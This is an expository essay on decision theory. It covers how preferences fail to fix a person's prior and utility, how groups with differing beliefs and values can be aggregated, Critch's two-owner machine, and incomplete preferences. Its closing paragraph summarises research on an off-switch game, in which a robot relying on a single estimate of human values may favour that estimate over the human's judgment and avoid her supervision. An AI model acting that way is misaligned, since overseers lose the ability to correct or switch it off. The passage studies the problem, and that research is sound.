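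Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. Broome explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990) that other theories combine prospects into gambles, and a gamble may require a coin toss to determine tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey combines events only with "or", and each event keeps its own probability. Savage kept acts separate from states, but *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on modeling agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that Jeffrey's events can include acts such as "I will take the job".

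The theory also has no outcomes whose value is independent of belief. One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome points out that the swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so even the value of the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. In the full theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized, we can always divide an event further in this way, so our three worlds are a simplification.

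Bolker's axioms include a complete and transitive ranking, a continuity condition, and two conditions specific to this theory, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires "*A* or *B*" to rank between *A* and *B* when the two can't both happen. Impartiality concerns a test of which of two equally good events is less likely. In the test, we join each event with "or" to the same better event. The less likely one dilutes the better event less, so the combination that contains it ranks higher. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer whatever third event we use. In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, Bolker (1967) stated that people who meet the axioms rank events by conditional expected utility for some prior and utility function, and described which other pairs would give the same ranking.

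The impartiality test only compares the probabilities of equally good events. We could use it to find out whether the nurse thinks she is more likely to be unhappy because of her colleagues or because of her flat, if the two are equally bad, but not whether she thinks she is more likely to be unhappy or to love the job.

Many philosophers object to Jeffrey's theory as a guide to action because it treats an act as evidence. Broome discusses twins who think alike and must each be nice or nasty. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and her sister gets nothing. Suppose one twin is 90 per cent sure that her sister will do whatever she does. Jeffrey's formula then values being nice at 4.5 and being nasty at 1.6, although she would do better by being nasty whatever her sister did. Broome replies that the formula is still a sound measure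 of how good an event would be, even if it is the wrong rule for choosing. The nurse's case avoids this problem if we assume that her choice is not evidence about what the new hospital is like.

### Nesov's ratio of two measures

Nesov multiplied the two columns of the nurse's table together and called the result "shouldness":

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*).

For the nurse this gives *q* = (0.25, 0.3, 0.45). Write *P*(*A*) for the total of *p* over the worlds in *A*, and *Q*(*A*) for the total of *q*. Then the value of an event is simply

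*U*(*A*) = *Q*(*A*) / *P*(*A*).

With a finite number of worlds, we can always choose the zero point and scale of utility so that *q* is positive and sums to 1. *q* then has the same form as a probability distribution, and we can condition it on evidence in the same way.

We can also draw each event as an arrow from the origin that goes *P*(*A*) to the right and *Q*(*A*) up. Better events have arrows with greater slopes. When *A* and *B* can't both happen, we find the arrow for "*A* or *B*" by putting one arrow at the end of the other. The ranking depends only on the order of the slopes, so we can turn or stretch the whole picture without changing the ranking, as long as we don't flip the picture over or push an arrow past the vertical.

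In algebra, this means replacing *P* and *Q* with mixtures of the two:

*P*′ = *aP* + *bQ*  and  *Q*′ = *cP* + *dQ*.

The coefficients can be any four numbers for which *ad* − *bc*, the determinant, is positive, provided *P*′ and *Q*′ also stay positive in every world. For any two events *A* and *B*, multiplying out gives

*Q*′(*A*)*P*′(*B*) − *Q*′(*B*)*P*′(*A*) = (*ad* − *bc*) × [*Q*(*A*)*P*(*B*) − *Q*(*B*)*P*(*A*)],

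because the terms in *P*(*A*)*P*(*B*) and *Q*(*A*)*Q*(*B*) cancel. If she ranks *A* above *B*, the bracket on the right is positive. The left-hand side must then be positive too, which means that *Q*′(*A*)/*P*′(*A*) is greater than *Q*′(*B*)/*P*′(*B*). Ties remain ties for the same reason. (Nesov wrote the mixture as *p*′ = α*p* + (1 − β)*q* and *q*′ = β*q* + (1 − α)*p* and required α to be greater than β, but the determinant is then α + β − 1, so α and β must add up to more than 1.)

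A change of this kind is called a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. Bolker's theorem already allowed for it. Samet and Schmeidler mention that the logician Kurt Gödel suggested the linear structure of these pairs to Jeffrey. Nesov made the rotation easy to see, and Abram Demski later used the picture of turning arrows in *Probability is Real and Value is Complex*.

For the nurse, let *p*′ = 0.75*p* + 0.25*q* and leave *q* as it is. Her new prior is (0.4375, 0.3, 0.2625). Dividing *q* by it gives new utilities of about 0.571, 1 and 1.714. Here are all seven events she could rank:

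| Event | *P* | *Q* | Value by *p* and *u* | *P*′ | Value by *p*′ and *u*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes and loves it | 0.2 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.2625 | 1.714 |
| Stays, or goes and loves it | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5625 | 1.333 |
| Stays | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Goes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays, or goes and is unhappy | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.7375 | 0.746 |
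| Goes and is unhappy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.571 |

The order is the same in both columns of values, including the three-way tie, but the two pairs describe different people. With *p* and *u*, she gives herself two chances in seven of loving the job if she goes, and loving it would mean a great deal to her. With *p*′ and *u*′, she is more hopeful, at three chances in eight, but has less to gain. Samet and Schmeidler show that this trade-off is general. A more "optimistic" prior always goes with a more "content" utility function, one in which moving from a good outcome to a better one adds relatively less.

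### When a machine brings its own prior

Suppose an AI has studied thousands of nurses who moved to similar hospitals. It thinks that if she goes, she is twice as likely to be unhappy as to love the job. It wants to combine this forecast with her values, so it drops her prior and keeps her utility function. Staying is still worth 1. Going is now worth

The weighted average utility is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2.25) / 3 = 1.083 under *u*, but (2 × 0.571 + 1 × 1.714) / 3 = 0.952 under *u*′.

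The AI advises her to go if it has extracted *u* and to stay if it has extracted *u*′. Both extractions reproduce every preference she has, so studying her ranking more carefully could not reveal an error in either.

The advice differs because the forecast puts the odds of being unhappy at 2 to 1, which is better than the 5 to 2 the doubtful nurse expected but worse than the 5 to 3 the hopeful nurse expected. Since the nurse was indifferent to begin with, any forecast between those two sets of odds will lead the two extractions to give different advice.

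As with the picnic, the conflict disappears if the AI updates her prior instead of replacing it. The AI can therefore help her without knowing which prior and utility function are hers, if it can work out how strongly its evidence favours each world. That is difficult if its forecast comes from training in which nobody can separate the evidence from the starting assumptions.

### Not every prior fits

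Nesov showed that the AI cannot assume just any convenient prior and let the utility function absorb the difference. Suppose someone ranks three possibilities, from best to worst, as a lottery win, a pay rise and losing her job, but would rather hear "you have had a pay rise or lost your job" than "you have won the lottery or lost your job". This is reasonable, because she has almost certainly not won the lottery, so the second message means she has almost certainly lost her job.

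Now try to explain her ranking with a prior that makes all three equally likely. The value of each message is then the plain average of two utilities. Both averages include the utility of losing her job, and a lottery win has a higher utility than a pay rise, so the message about the lottery must come out ahead. No choice of utilities can reverse this. A prior of 0.01 for the win, 0.5 for the pay rise and 0.49 for losing her job explains her ranking easily. With utilities of 3, 1.5 and 0, the message about the lottery is worth 0.06 and the message about the pay rise about 0.76. (Nesov's own numbers give the best possibility a probability of zero for simplicity.)

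Some priors therefore cannot produce a given person's preferences, whatever utility function they are combined with. This holds only if she ranks overlapping events, such as the two messages. An observer who sees her choose only between acts that share no worlds can make any prior fit by giving each act whatever utility he needs. When a reader raised a similar objection, Nesov answered that an assumed prior may turn out to be suitable but is not guaranteed to be.

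Nesov concluded that choosing a prior is part of formalising a person's preference, and that we can't finish formalising it without considering her values, which are complicated. Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, later drew on this result when he asked whether a prior is something a person values. Nesov's conclusion is sound if the aim is to reproduce her preferences. It doesn't follow that her values should influence how anyone predicts the weather. A forecaster can use whatever prior predicts best, as long as nobody mistakes it for hers and combines it with a utility function extracted alongside a different prior.

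### How much freedom remains

With only three worlds, there are few comparisons to make, and the ranking in the table fits many more pairs than the rotations provide. If the nurse also ranks much finer events, such as going, loving the job and having a north-facing office, Bolker's uniqueness theorem applies, and rotations are the only freedom left. Her possible priors then lie along a single line:

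*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × [1 − *t* + *t* × *u*(*x*)].

The example above used *t* = 0.25. To keep all her probabilities positive, *t* must lie between −0.8 and 2. Her probability of staying is 0.3 everywhere on this line, because staying is as good as her prospects overall. The other 0.7 can be split between being unhappy and loving the job in any proportion. Near one end of the line she is almost certain that she would hate the job, and near the other that she would love it. Her ranking doesn't constrain her belief about which would happen, though this is the belief that matters most to someone advising her on whether to go.

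As Broome points out, this is more freedom than Savage's theorem permits, since that theorem fixes the prior. But it is less than Karni's reweighting allows. Without Savage's assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state, that reweighting works with any positive function *g*(*s*). A rotation that leaves *q* unchanged is a reweighting of the same kind, but only with functions of the form *a* + *b* × *u*(*x*), so it must treat equally good worlds alike. Other functions fail because Jeffrey divides by the probability of the event. For example, doubling the weight of one of two equally good worlds would change the result of the impartiality test.

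The range of a person's utilities limits the freedom further. Suppose the nurse also thinks there is a remote chance of something worth 101 to her and an equally remote chance of something worth −99. (Bolker's version allows negative values of *Q*.) To keep these probabilities positive, *t* must now stay between −0.01 and 0.01. The odds of her being unhappy if she goes are then between about 2.46 to 1 and 2.54 to 1. Under every pair, the AI's forecast of 2 to 1 is now good news and going is the better choice.

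If her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, *t* must be zero. Her ranking then fixes her prior completely and her utility function up to scale and zero point. The utilities must be unlimited in both directions, because a rotation can turn a function that is unlimited in only one direction into a bounded one. Most theories forbid unlimited utilities, since attaching suitable probabilities to ever better prizes would then produce gambles of infinite value. Jeffrey's theory can allow unlimited utilities because it has no such gambles.

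Few people could say whether their own preferences are of this kind. Broome notes that such preferences must have no best and no worst prospect, but that this isn't sufficient. Jeffrey gave an exact condition, which Broome calls "intuitively opaque". The reassuring calculation with 101 and −99 works only if the nurse has definite preferences about events that include very remote and extreme possibilities, and an observer is least likely to see those preferences.

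Researchers have also looked for richer evidence. In his dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), Richard Bradley treats the many pairs in Jeffrey's theory as a formal version of an old problem, that people's behaviour does not settle what they believe and desire. He looks for a solution in people's attitudes to conditional information, of the form "if this, then that". Samet and Schmeidler return to Savage's acts. In their model, each act the author could have chosen, such as sending her paper to another journal, gives her a new ranking of events. If the set of acts is large enough and the rankings agree in certain ways, exactly one prior and one utility function (up to scale and zero point) fit them all. Her choices can't reveal most of these rankings, because she sends the paper to only one journal and can't control most of the events.

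### Whether she has beliefs of her own

The rotation is good evidence for the weak thesis. Getting from there to the strong thesis requires a further premise, that having a belief is nothing more than having certain preferences. Many decision theorists have accepted something like this premise. They rely on representation theorems such as Savage's and Bolker's, under which anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented as having a prior and a utility function. On a common interpretation, the prior and the utility function are just constructions from the preferences.

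The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that this confuses a representation with what it represents. We could represent a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. The theorem would assign him the same prior and utility function as before, and both would be wrong. Because the theorem concerns only preferences, connecting its results to anyone's state of mind requires a separate claim, and Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against that claim.

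Some of this evidence comes from everyday life. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not to save $10 on a computer that costs $2,295. People who know cockroaches are harmless will still leave the room to avoid touching one. We could adjust their utilities to fit whatever they do, but then utility would include every passing impulse and would no longer measure what they value. Researchers have also found systematic violations of expected utility theory in experiments, and psychologists have developed models that predict choices better.

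Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, objects that defining belief by preference turns the advice to maximize expected utility into a truism. If we tell the nurse to choose whatever has the highest expected utility by her own beliefs and values, we assume that she might not. But if her beliefs and values are defined as whatever makes her preferences maximize expected utility, she can't fail to follow the advice. Easwaran also notes that many philosophers think beliefs should aim at the truth, whereas the theorems derive the standards for belief from its role in guiding action. He therefore starts with probabilities and utilities and works out which preferences a person ought to have.

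A defender of the strong thesis could retreat to the view that only what all the pairs have in common is real. Lyle Zynda proposed something similar about degrees of belief. On his view, it can be a fact that someone thinks one thing more likely than another, but not that she thinks it much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we need facts about how much more likely she thinks it to explain ordinary behavior. For example, people decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

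In Jeffrey's theory, the retreat would mean giving up even more. With *t* = 0, the nurse thinks she is more likely to stay (0.3) than to go and love the job (0.2). With *t* = 0.5, her probability of going and loving it is 0.325, which reverses the order. If only the common features were real, there would be no fact about which of these she thinks more likely, even if she has just told us.

For someone who believes in such facts, the most obvious evidence is what she tells us. Her possible priors lie on a line, so one number is enough to identify hers. If she says she has two chances in seven of loving the job, *t* is 0, *u* is the right utility function and the AI should advise her to go. If she says three in eight, it should use *u*′ and advise her to stay. She might answer carelessly or to impress someone, but we can check her answer against how she arrived at it. Perhaps she knows seven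 nurses who made the same move, and two of them love it there.

We can also learn from how she responds to evidence. The pairs still imply the same preferences after any update, so we have to look at her beliefs about many subjects, including ones she doesn't care about. If her estimates usually follow the frequencies she has observed, whether the news is good or bad, we have a reason to prefer *t* = 0 that does not depend on her choices. A prior with *t* above 0 makes good outcomes look more likely than those estimates do, and a prior with *t* below 0 makes bad ones look more likely. Her emotions are evidence too. Someone who gave herself two chances in seven of loving the job should be somewhat more surprised to find that she loves it than someone who gave herself three in eight, although we could hardly measure so small a difference in one person.

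Some kinds of evidence beyond choice still don't separate belief from value. Samet and Schmeidler point to what people write about their lives online, and to a study in which brain signals, recorded while people only looked at products, predicted which ones they would later choose. If a brain scan showed how pleased the nurse would be by each piece of news, we could learn her ranking without observing any choices. But it would be the same ranking as before, with the same line of priors. To find her place on the line, we need evidence about how likely she thinks things are.

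Such evidence may also conflict with her preferences. Every prior on the line gives her a 0.3 chance of staying. If she says, with good reason, that the chance is one half, no pair fits both her ranking and her stated belief. Meacham and Weisberg give reason to expect such conflicts, because the findings that count against defining belief by preference also suggest that people's beliefs, desires and preferences are not related by expected utility. Anyone who wanted to extract her values would then have to decide whether to correct her preferences or her stated beliefs.

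## Incomplete preferences and people who disagree about the facts, 1979 to 2025

The nurse's ranking fits a whole line of prior-utility pairs, but groups often have too few to choose from. If the members differ in both beliefs and values, the only pair that respects everything they agree on may be one member's own. This matters for an AI that serves a family, a company or a country. A single person who hasn't made up her mind can be in much the same position, and an observer who extracts one prior and one utility function from her will have to invent part of them.

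### Why a group may have no prior of its own

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining people's preferences over lotteries with stated odds. Suppose that every member of a group ranks these lotteries by expected utility, and that the group does too. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) points out that many real disagreements are between people who want the same things and have different views about how to get them.

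In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser looked for a rule that would combine people's probabilities into a group prior and, separately, their utilities into a group utility function. They found that no such rule could respect unanimous preferences without making one member a dictator. Ten years later Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, whose dollar and yen example we met earlier, studied two people who have different priors and different utilities but agree that some prize is better than another. They found that the only prior-utility pairs that respect all the strict preferences the two people share are their own two pairs.

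Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that the problem arises even for one group with fixed beliefs and values, not only when a rule must work for every possible group, provided that nobody's prior or utility function is a mixture of the others'. If the group must share any strict preference that all its members have, it has to copy one member's preferences. A stronger condition also requires the group to prefer an option that is better for one member and no worse for anyone else. Copying one member breaks this condition whenever she is indifferent and another member isn't. Under the stronger condition, Mongin found no solution unless the members share a prior or a utility function.

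We can see why with two people. Suppose Ann and Ben share a flat and hold a ticket that will win them a piano, a pool table or nothing, depending on whether it rains tomorrow. Ann thinks rain is 80 per cent likely and Ben thinks it is 20 per cent likely. Ann values the piano at 10 and the pool table at 4, Ben values them the other way round, and both value nothing at 0. Multiplying each probability by each utility gives what each prize would contribute to the value of a ticket:

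| | Piano if it rains | Pool table if it rains | Piano if it is dry | Pool table if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Sum | 8.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.8 |

If we treat the four combinations of weather and prize as separate outcomes, we can apply Harsanyi's theorem to them. For the group's ranking to respect unanimity, its row must equal *a* times Ann's row plus *b* times Ben's, for some weights *a* and *b*. If the group also has a prior and a utility function, each entry in its row is a probability times a utility, so the ratio of the piano's entry to the pool table's must be the same in both kinds of weather. But with equal weights, the ratio is 8.8 to 5.2 in the rain and 5.2 to 8.8 in the dry. For any weights, cross-multiplying the two ratios and subtracting gives 50.4 × *a* × *b*. The ratios are equal only if this is zero, which requires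 one of the weights to be zero, and then the group's prior and utility function are just Ann's or Ben's.

The number 50.4 is the product of a difference in beliefs (0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6) and a difference in values (10 × 10 − 4 × 4 = 84). If Ann and Ben agreed about either the weather or the prizes, the product would be zero and they could compromise.

Averaging Ann's and Ben's probabilities and utilities puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent and the value of each prize at 7. Suppose they are offered a ticket that wins the piano if it rains and the pool table if it doesn't. Each of them values the ticket at 8.8 and a fair coin toss between the two prizes at only 7. Under the averaged figures, the ticket and the toss are both worth 7, so a machine that used those figures could choose the toss even though Ann and Ben both prefer the ticket.

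The sums in the bottom row are still a consistent basis for choosing, like the undivided values in Rubin's theorem. We could attribute them to someone who puts rain at 50 per cent and values a piano at 17.6 in the rain and 10.4 in the dry, though neither Ann nor Ben cares about the weather when the piano arrives. That reading is little help if we want the split between probability and utility to mean something. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, a sequel to the 1989 result, allows utilities to depend on the state but requires them to be identifiable, and still finds that a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

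The flat therefore fits the strong thesis's description of individuals. It has a coherent preference, but there is no fact about what probability it assigns to rain. Ann and Ben do have beliefs about the rain, though, so a preference of this kind can still depend on someone's beliefs.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Perhaps a group should not follow every unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal, so he prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. If each puts his own chance at 85 per cent, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to him, and both prefer to fight.

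The two gentlemen can't both be right about the odds. Whoever wins, their utilities will add up to −4, against 0 if they go home. They both want the duel because their disagreement about the facts cancels out their disagreement about who should die. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity". Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that it should be forbidden.

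They therefore count unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities. If everyone assigns the same probability to every event that two options depend on, and everyone is indifferent between the options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that society meets this condition exactly when its prior is a weighted sum of the members' priors, with weights adding up to 1, and its utility function is a weighted sum of their utility functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and without further conditions one member could have all the weight.

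Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities settles what society should think when people disagree. The proof begins with an event that everyone thinks is 50 per cent likely. Everyone is then indifferent between getting the better of two prizes if the event happens and getting it if the event doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also put the event at 50 per cent. Because the theory assumes that events can be divided as finely as we like, this forces society's probability for every event to be a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities.

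With equal weights, Ann and Ben's group again has the averaged pair, and its indifference between the ticket and the coin toss no longer counts as a mistake. Ann and Ben both like the ticket only because each expects to win the prize they want.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, defend the same idea by comparing two kinds of trade. When people trade because their tastes differ, nobody has made a mistake, since tastes can't be wrong, but when they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may well be mistaken. A choice passes their test if some single belief would justify it for everyone, even if nobody holds that belief. The duel fails because the first gentleman needs his chance of winning to be above 5/6, while his opponent needs that same chance to be below 1/6. Ann and Ben's ticket fails too, since it beats a coin toss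 for Ann only if rain is more likely than not, and for Ben only if rain is less likely than not.

However, people can also agree on a probability for incompatible reasons, and *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this as an objection to the 2004 condition. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of three depots. Ann phones the first depot and Ben phones the second, and neither has it. Each then thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the parcel is at the third depot, so the condition makes the group assign 50 per cent too. If Ann and Ben shared what they had learned, they would know the parcel was at the third depot. The paper adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to pool their information.

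These proposals all depend on knowing what each person believes. An observer who had recorded only the duellists' preferences could explain them equally well by assuming that both men think the duel is an even contest but care much more about winning than about dying. In that case, their agreement would not be spurious. Whether a unanimous preference deserves respect can therefore depend on how people's preferences divide into beliefs and utilities, which their choices alone do not reveal.

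### A machine with two owners

When we average two priors, their weights change as evidence comes in. If we give Alice's and Bob's priors equal weight, we are in effect unsure which of them is right, so we should become more confident in whoever better predicted what happens next. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that when two people share a machine, the weight it gives each person's preferences has to shift in a similar way.

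He considers two people, companies or countries that might build one machine to act for both. They have to agree on a policy, which says what the machine will do after any sequence of observations. A policy is efficient (or "Pareto optimal") if no other policy looks better to both owners, with each judging by their own beliefs. If the machine can also choose between policies at random, the efficient policies are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum of what the two owners expect to get. Critch works out what such a machine must do once it has made some observations *o*. It chooses whatever maximises

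*w*₁ × *P*₁(*o*) × *E*₁[*U*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*o*) × *E*₂[*U*₂ | *o*].

Here *w*₁ is the first owner's initial weight, and *P*₁(*o*) is the probability she gave in advance to the machine's later observations, given its actions. The last factor is her expected utility under her updated beliefs. The machine therefore evaluates each person's interests using that person's own beliefs, and multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what it observed.

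Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the machine is about to see a coin toss. Alice thinks heads is 90 per cent likely and Bob thinks 10 per cent. If the coin lands heads, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.9 and 0.1. A second head would make them about 0.988 and 0.012.

Critch's example uses the colour a robot's sensor reports instead of a coin, but the numbers are the same. The robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake after heads and Bob the whole cake after tails, each is 90% sure of getting the cake and so expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. It always halves the cake if Alice's weight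 is between a third and two thirds, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

Both owners will accept the shifting weights before the toss because each expects to gain from them. Alice expects her own weight to average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, Bob expects the same average for his, and each thinks the other is making a bad bet.

Afterwards one of them has no cake. If the coin lands tails, Alice still wants cake as much as before, and she would now prefer the robot to cut it in half. She may think she was unlucky rather than wrong, and if she can still reprogram the robot, she has a reason to try. Whichever way the coin lands, their total utility is 30 instead of the 40 they would have had by sharing, just as the duel leaves the gentlemen with −4 between them. The losses can also build up. After three heads in a row, Alice's weight is 729 times Bob's, and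 his preferences will have almost no effect on what the robot does, even in matters unrelated to coins.

The cake bet fails Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test, since no single belief about the coin makes the bet better than sharing for both people. Whether it should therefore be forbidden seems to depend on whom the machine serves. Two owners who are free to buy separate machines will sign only a deal that each thinks is good, given their own beliefs. Critch is interested in this case because he hopes that better bargains will make countries less likely to race each other to build AI. But citizens who never negotiated a deal have not agreed to lose their say when they predict badly.

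Critch also assumes that both owners know what the other believes and have already taken it into account. Without this assumption, Alice might learn something from Bob's confidence in tails and change her mind, or offer him more control of the machine in return for his information. Efficiency does not guarantee fairness, since a policy that ignores Bob entirely is efficient. Any method for learning the owners' beliefs would also have to stop them from lying to get a better deal.

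Critch notes that the resulting machine behaves like a single agent who is unsure about a hidden fact, where either the world works as Alice thinks and her utility function is the right one to maximise, or the same is true of Bob. The machine can therefore seem to be learning whose values are correct. Critch grants that many people would call this mixture of "is" and "ought" a mistake, but suggests it might explain why people sometimes feel they have discovered the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

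The machine's behaviour can also be explained without saying that it rewards accurate forecasts. The formula always multiplies Alice's probability for the observations by the utility she expects after them, so Karni's reweighting leaves the machine's behaviour unchanged as long as the machine can't influence the coin. We could describe Alice as thinking that heads is 50 per cent likely and valuing a whole cake at 54 after heads and 6 after tails. The products are still 27 and 3, so she still gets the cake after heads. If we also describe Bob as thinking that heads is 50 per cent likely, but valuing a whole cake at 6 after heads and 54 after tails, then both of them predicted the coin equally well and their weights stay equal. Alice gets the cake after heads because she wants it more than Bob does. The owners' preferences therefore determine what an efficient machine should do, but not whether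 it is rewarding Alice for her forecast.

### One person with gaps in her ranking

A group can have a set of priors instead of a single average. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), every prior in society's set is a weighted average of its members' priors. Society shares any belief on which its members all agree, and its uncertainty extends no further than their disagreement. Decision theorists also use sets of priors to model one person who can't rank all her options.

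A set of prior-utility pairs represents a person's incomplete preferences if she holds one option to be at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every pair. If some pairs favor one option and others favor the other, she doesn't rank the two. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau 2006) describes several forms this can take. She may have definite values and a range of beliefs, or definite beliefs and a range of values. She may be vague about both, so that any of her possible priors can go with any of her possible utility functions. Or particular beliefs may go with particular values. For example, a voter might be torn between thinking that taxes greatly harm growth and growth matters most, and thinking that taxes do little harm and equality matters most. She may never have seriously considered combining the factual beliefs of one outlook with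 the values of the other.

Such sets can include members that are not prior-utility pairs. Someone torn between Ann's outlook and Ben's shares every preference the two have in common. The bottom row of their table also respects those preferences, so it is compatible with her ranking, but it can't be split into beliefs and values in the ordinary way. Nau proves that if we drop completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's conditions, the usual assumption that prizes keep their value across states guarantees only that at least one member of the set is a prior-utility pair. We need a stronger version of the assumption to guarantee that every member is.

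*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) also uses this assumption to divide a set of expected utilities into separate sets of probabilities and utilities. Like Karni, Nau considers the assumption arbitrary and untestable, so allowing for gaps in preferences adds to the problem of separating probabilities from utilities rather than solving it.

Incomplete preferences also make evidence harder to gather. When theorists extended Rubin's axioms to people who leave some options unranked, they found that asking a person to compare options two at a time doesn't always reveal which set of pairs she has. For example, two farmers might have to decide what to plant before they know whether the summer will be wet.

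| | Wet summer | Dry summer | Value if wet is 25% likely | Value if wet is 50% likely | Value if wet is 75% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 100 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Millet | 0 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| A mixture | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

One farmer has heard two forecasts, which put the chance of a wet summer at 25 and 75 per cent, and thinks that one of them must be right. The other has no forecast and considers anything from 25 to 75 per cent reasonable. They have the same values, and they will give the same answer when asked to compare any two plans. This is because the difference in value between two plans changes at a steady rate as the probability rises, so a plan that is better at both 25 and 75 per cent is better everywhere in between. Neither farmer can rank any two of these three crops.

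But suppose we offer all three crops at once and each farmer rules out any crop that isn't best under at least one of her priors. The farmer with two forecasts rules out the mixture, because millet is better under one forecast and rice is better under the other. The farmer with the whole range keeps it, because it is best at 50 per cent. An observer who collects only comparisons between two options can't tell the two farmers apart, however many he collects.

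### What to do with a set of pairs

Making the farmer pick a single prior would avoid all this, but Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) explain in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* why she might refuse. They imagine a policymaker who accepts Savage's axioms and learns from his theorem that she should have a probability for the world warming by at least two degrees within five years, but not what that probability should be. If she has little information, it seems more rational to say nothing than to claim knowledge she lacks. If the farmer can't defend one probability over another close to it, she also can't defend a choice that depends on the difference. At a 39 per cent chance of a wet summer, she should plant millet (worth 61, against 60 for the mixture), and at 41 per cent she should plant the mixture (worth 60, against 59 for millet).

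But she has to plant something, and one cautious rule is to change course only when the change is better under every pair. Gilboa and colleagues call preferences of this kind "objectively" rational, meaning that the decision maker could convince any reasonable person who accepted her goals. They compare the rule to criminal law, which acquits unless guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt. The farmer's rule also needs a default, which is to keep whichever seed she already has, rice or millet. A machine that followed this rule for her would mostly leave things as they were, so whoever chose the starting point would usually have decided what she planted.

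A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under some pair. She can then always act, and some consistent outlook always supports her choice, but she can use different outlooks to justify different choices. Suppose she has rice seed, and a dealer offers to swap it for millet at a cost of 5. If a wet summer is 25 per cent likely, the swap takes her from 25 to 70, so she may accept. The dealer then offers to swap the millet back for rice at a further cost of 5. If a wet summer is 75 per cent likely, this takes her from 20 to 65, so she may accept again. She then has the rice she started with and has lost 10. To prevent this, she or a machine acting for her would have to remember earlier choices and refuse any new one that completed such a circle.

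She could also guard against the worst case by choosing the option whose lowest value under any pair is highest. This rule goes back to Gilboa and Schmeidler in 1989. It selects the mixture, which is worth 60 whatever happens, because the other two crops could be worth as little as 25. The farmer with two forecasts would plant something neither forecast recommends and give up 15 compared with following the right one. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues show that, under suitable axioms, a single set of priors can determine both which preferences the decision maker can defend to others and what she chooses when she has to decide anyway. She can defend a preference if every prior in the set supports it, and she applies the worst-case rule to the same set when the priors disagree.

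Their model assumes that she knows her own utility function. If she is also unsure about her values, the worst-case rule has the problem of units that Rubin compared to a group decision. Suppose one of her utility functions gives two options values of 6 and 4, and another gives them 3 and 5. The options' worst values are 3 and 4, so the rule chooses the second option. Multiplying the second utility function by 4 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but its values become 12 and 20. The worst values are then 6 and 4, so the rule chooses the first option. Someone has to decide how to compare the two scales, because her preferences don't determine this.

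An assistant can also ask. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a game in which a robot tries to serve a human whose utility function it must learn. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or leave the decision to the human, who may let it go ahead or switch it off. They prove that if the human always chooses rationally, the robot will always stay under her supervision. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will do so only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants, because a robot that relies on a single best estimate may favor that estimate over her judgment.

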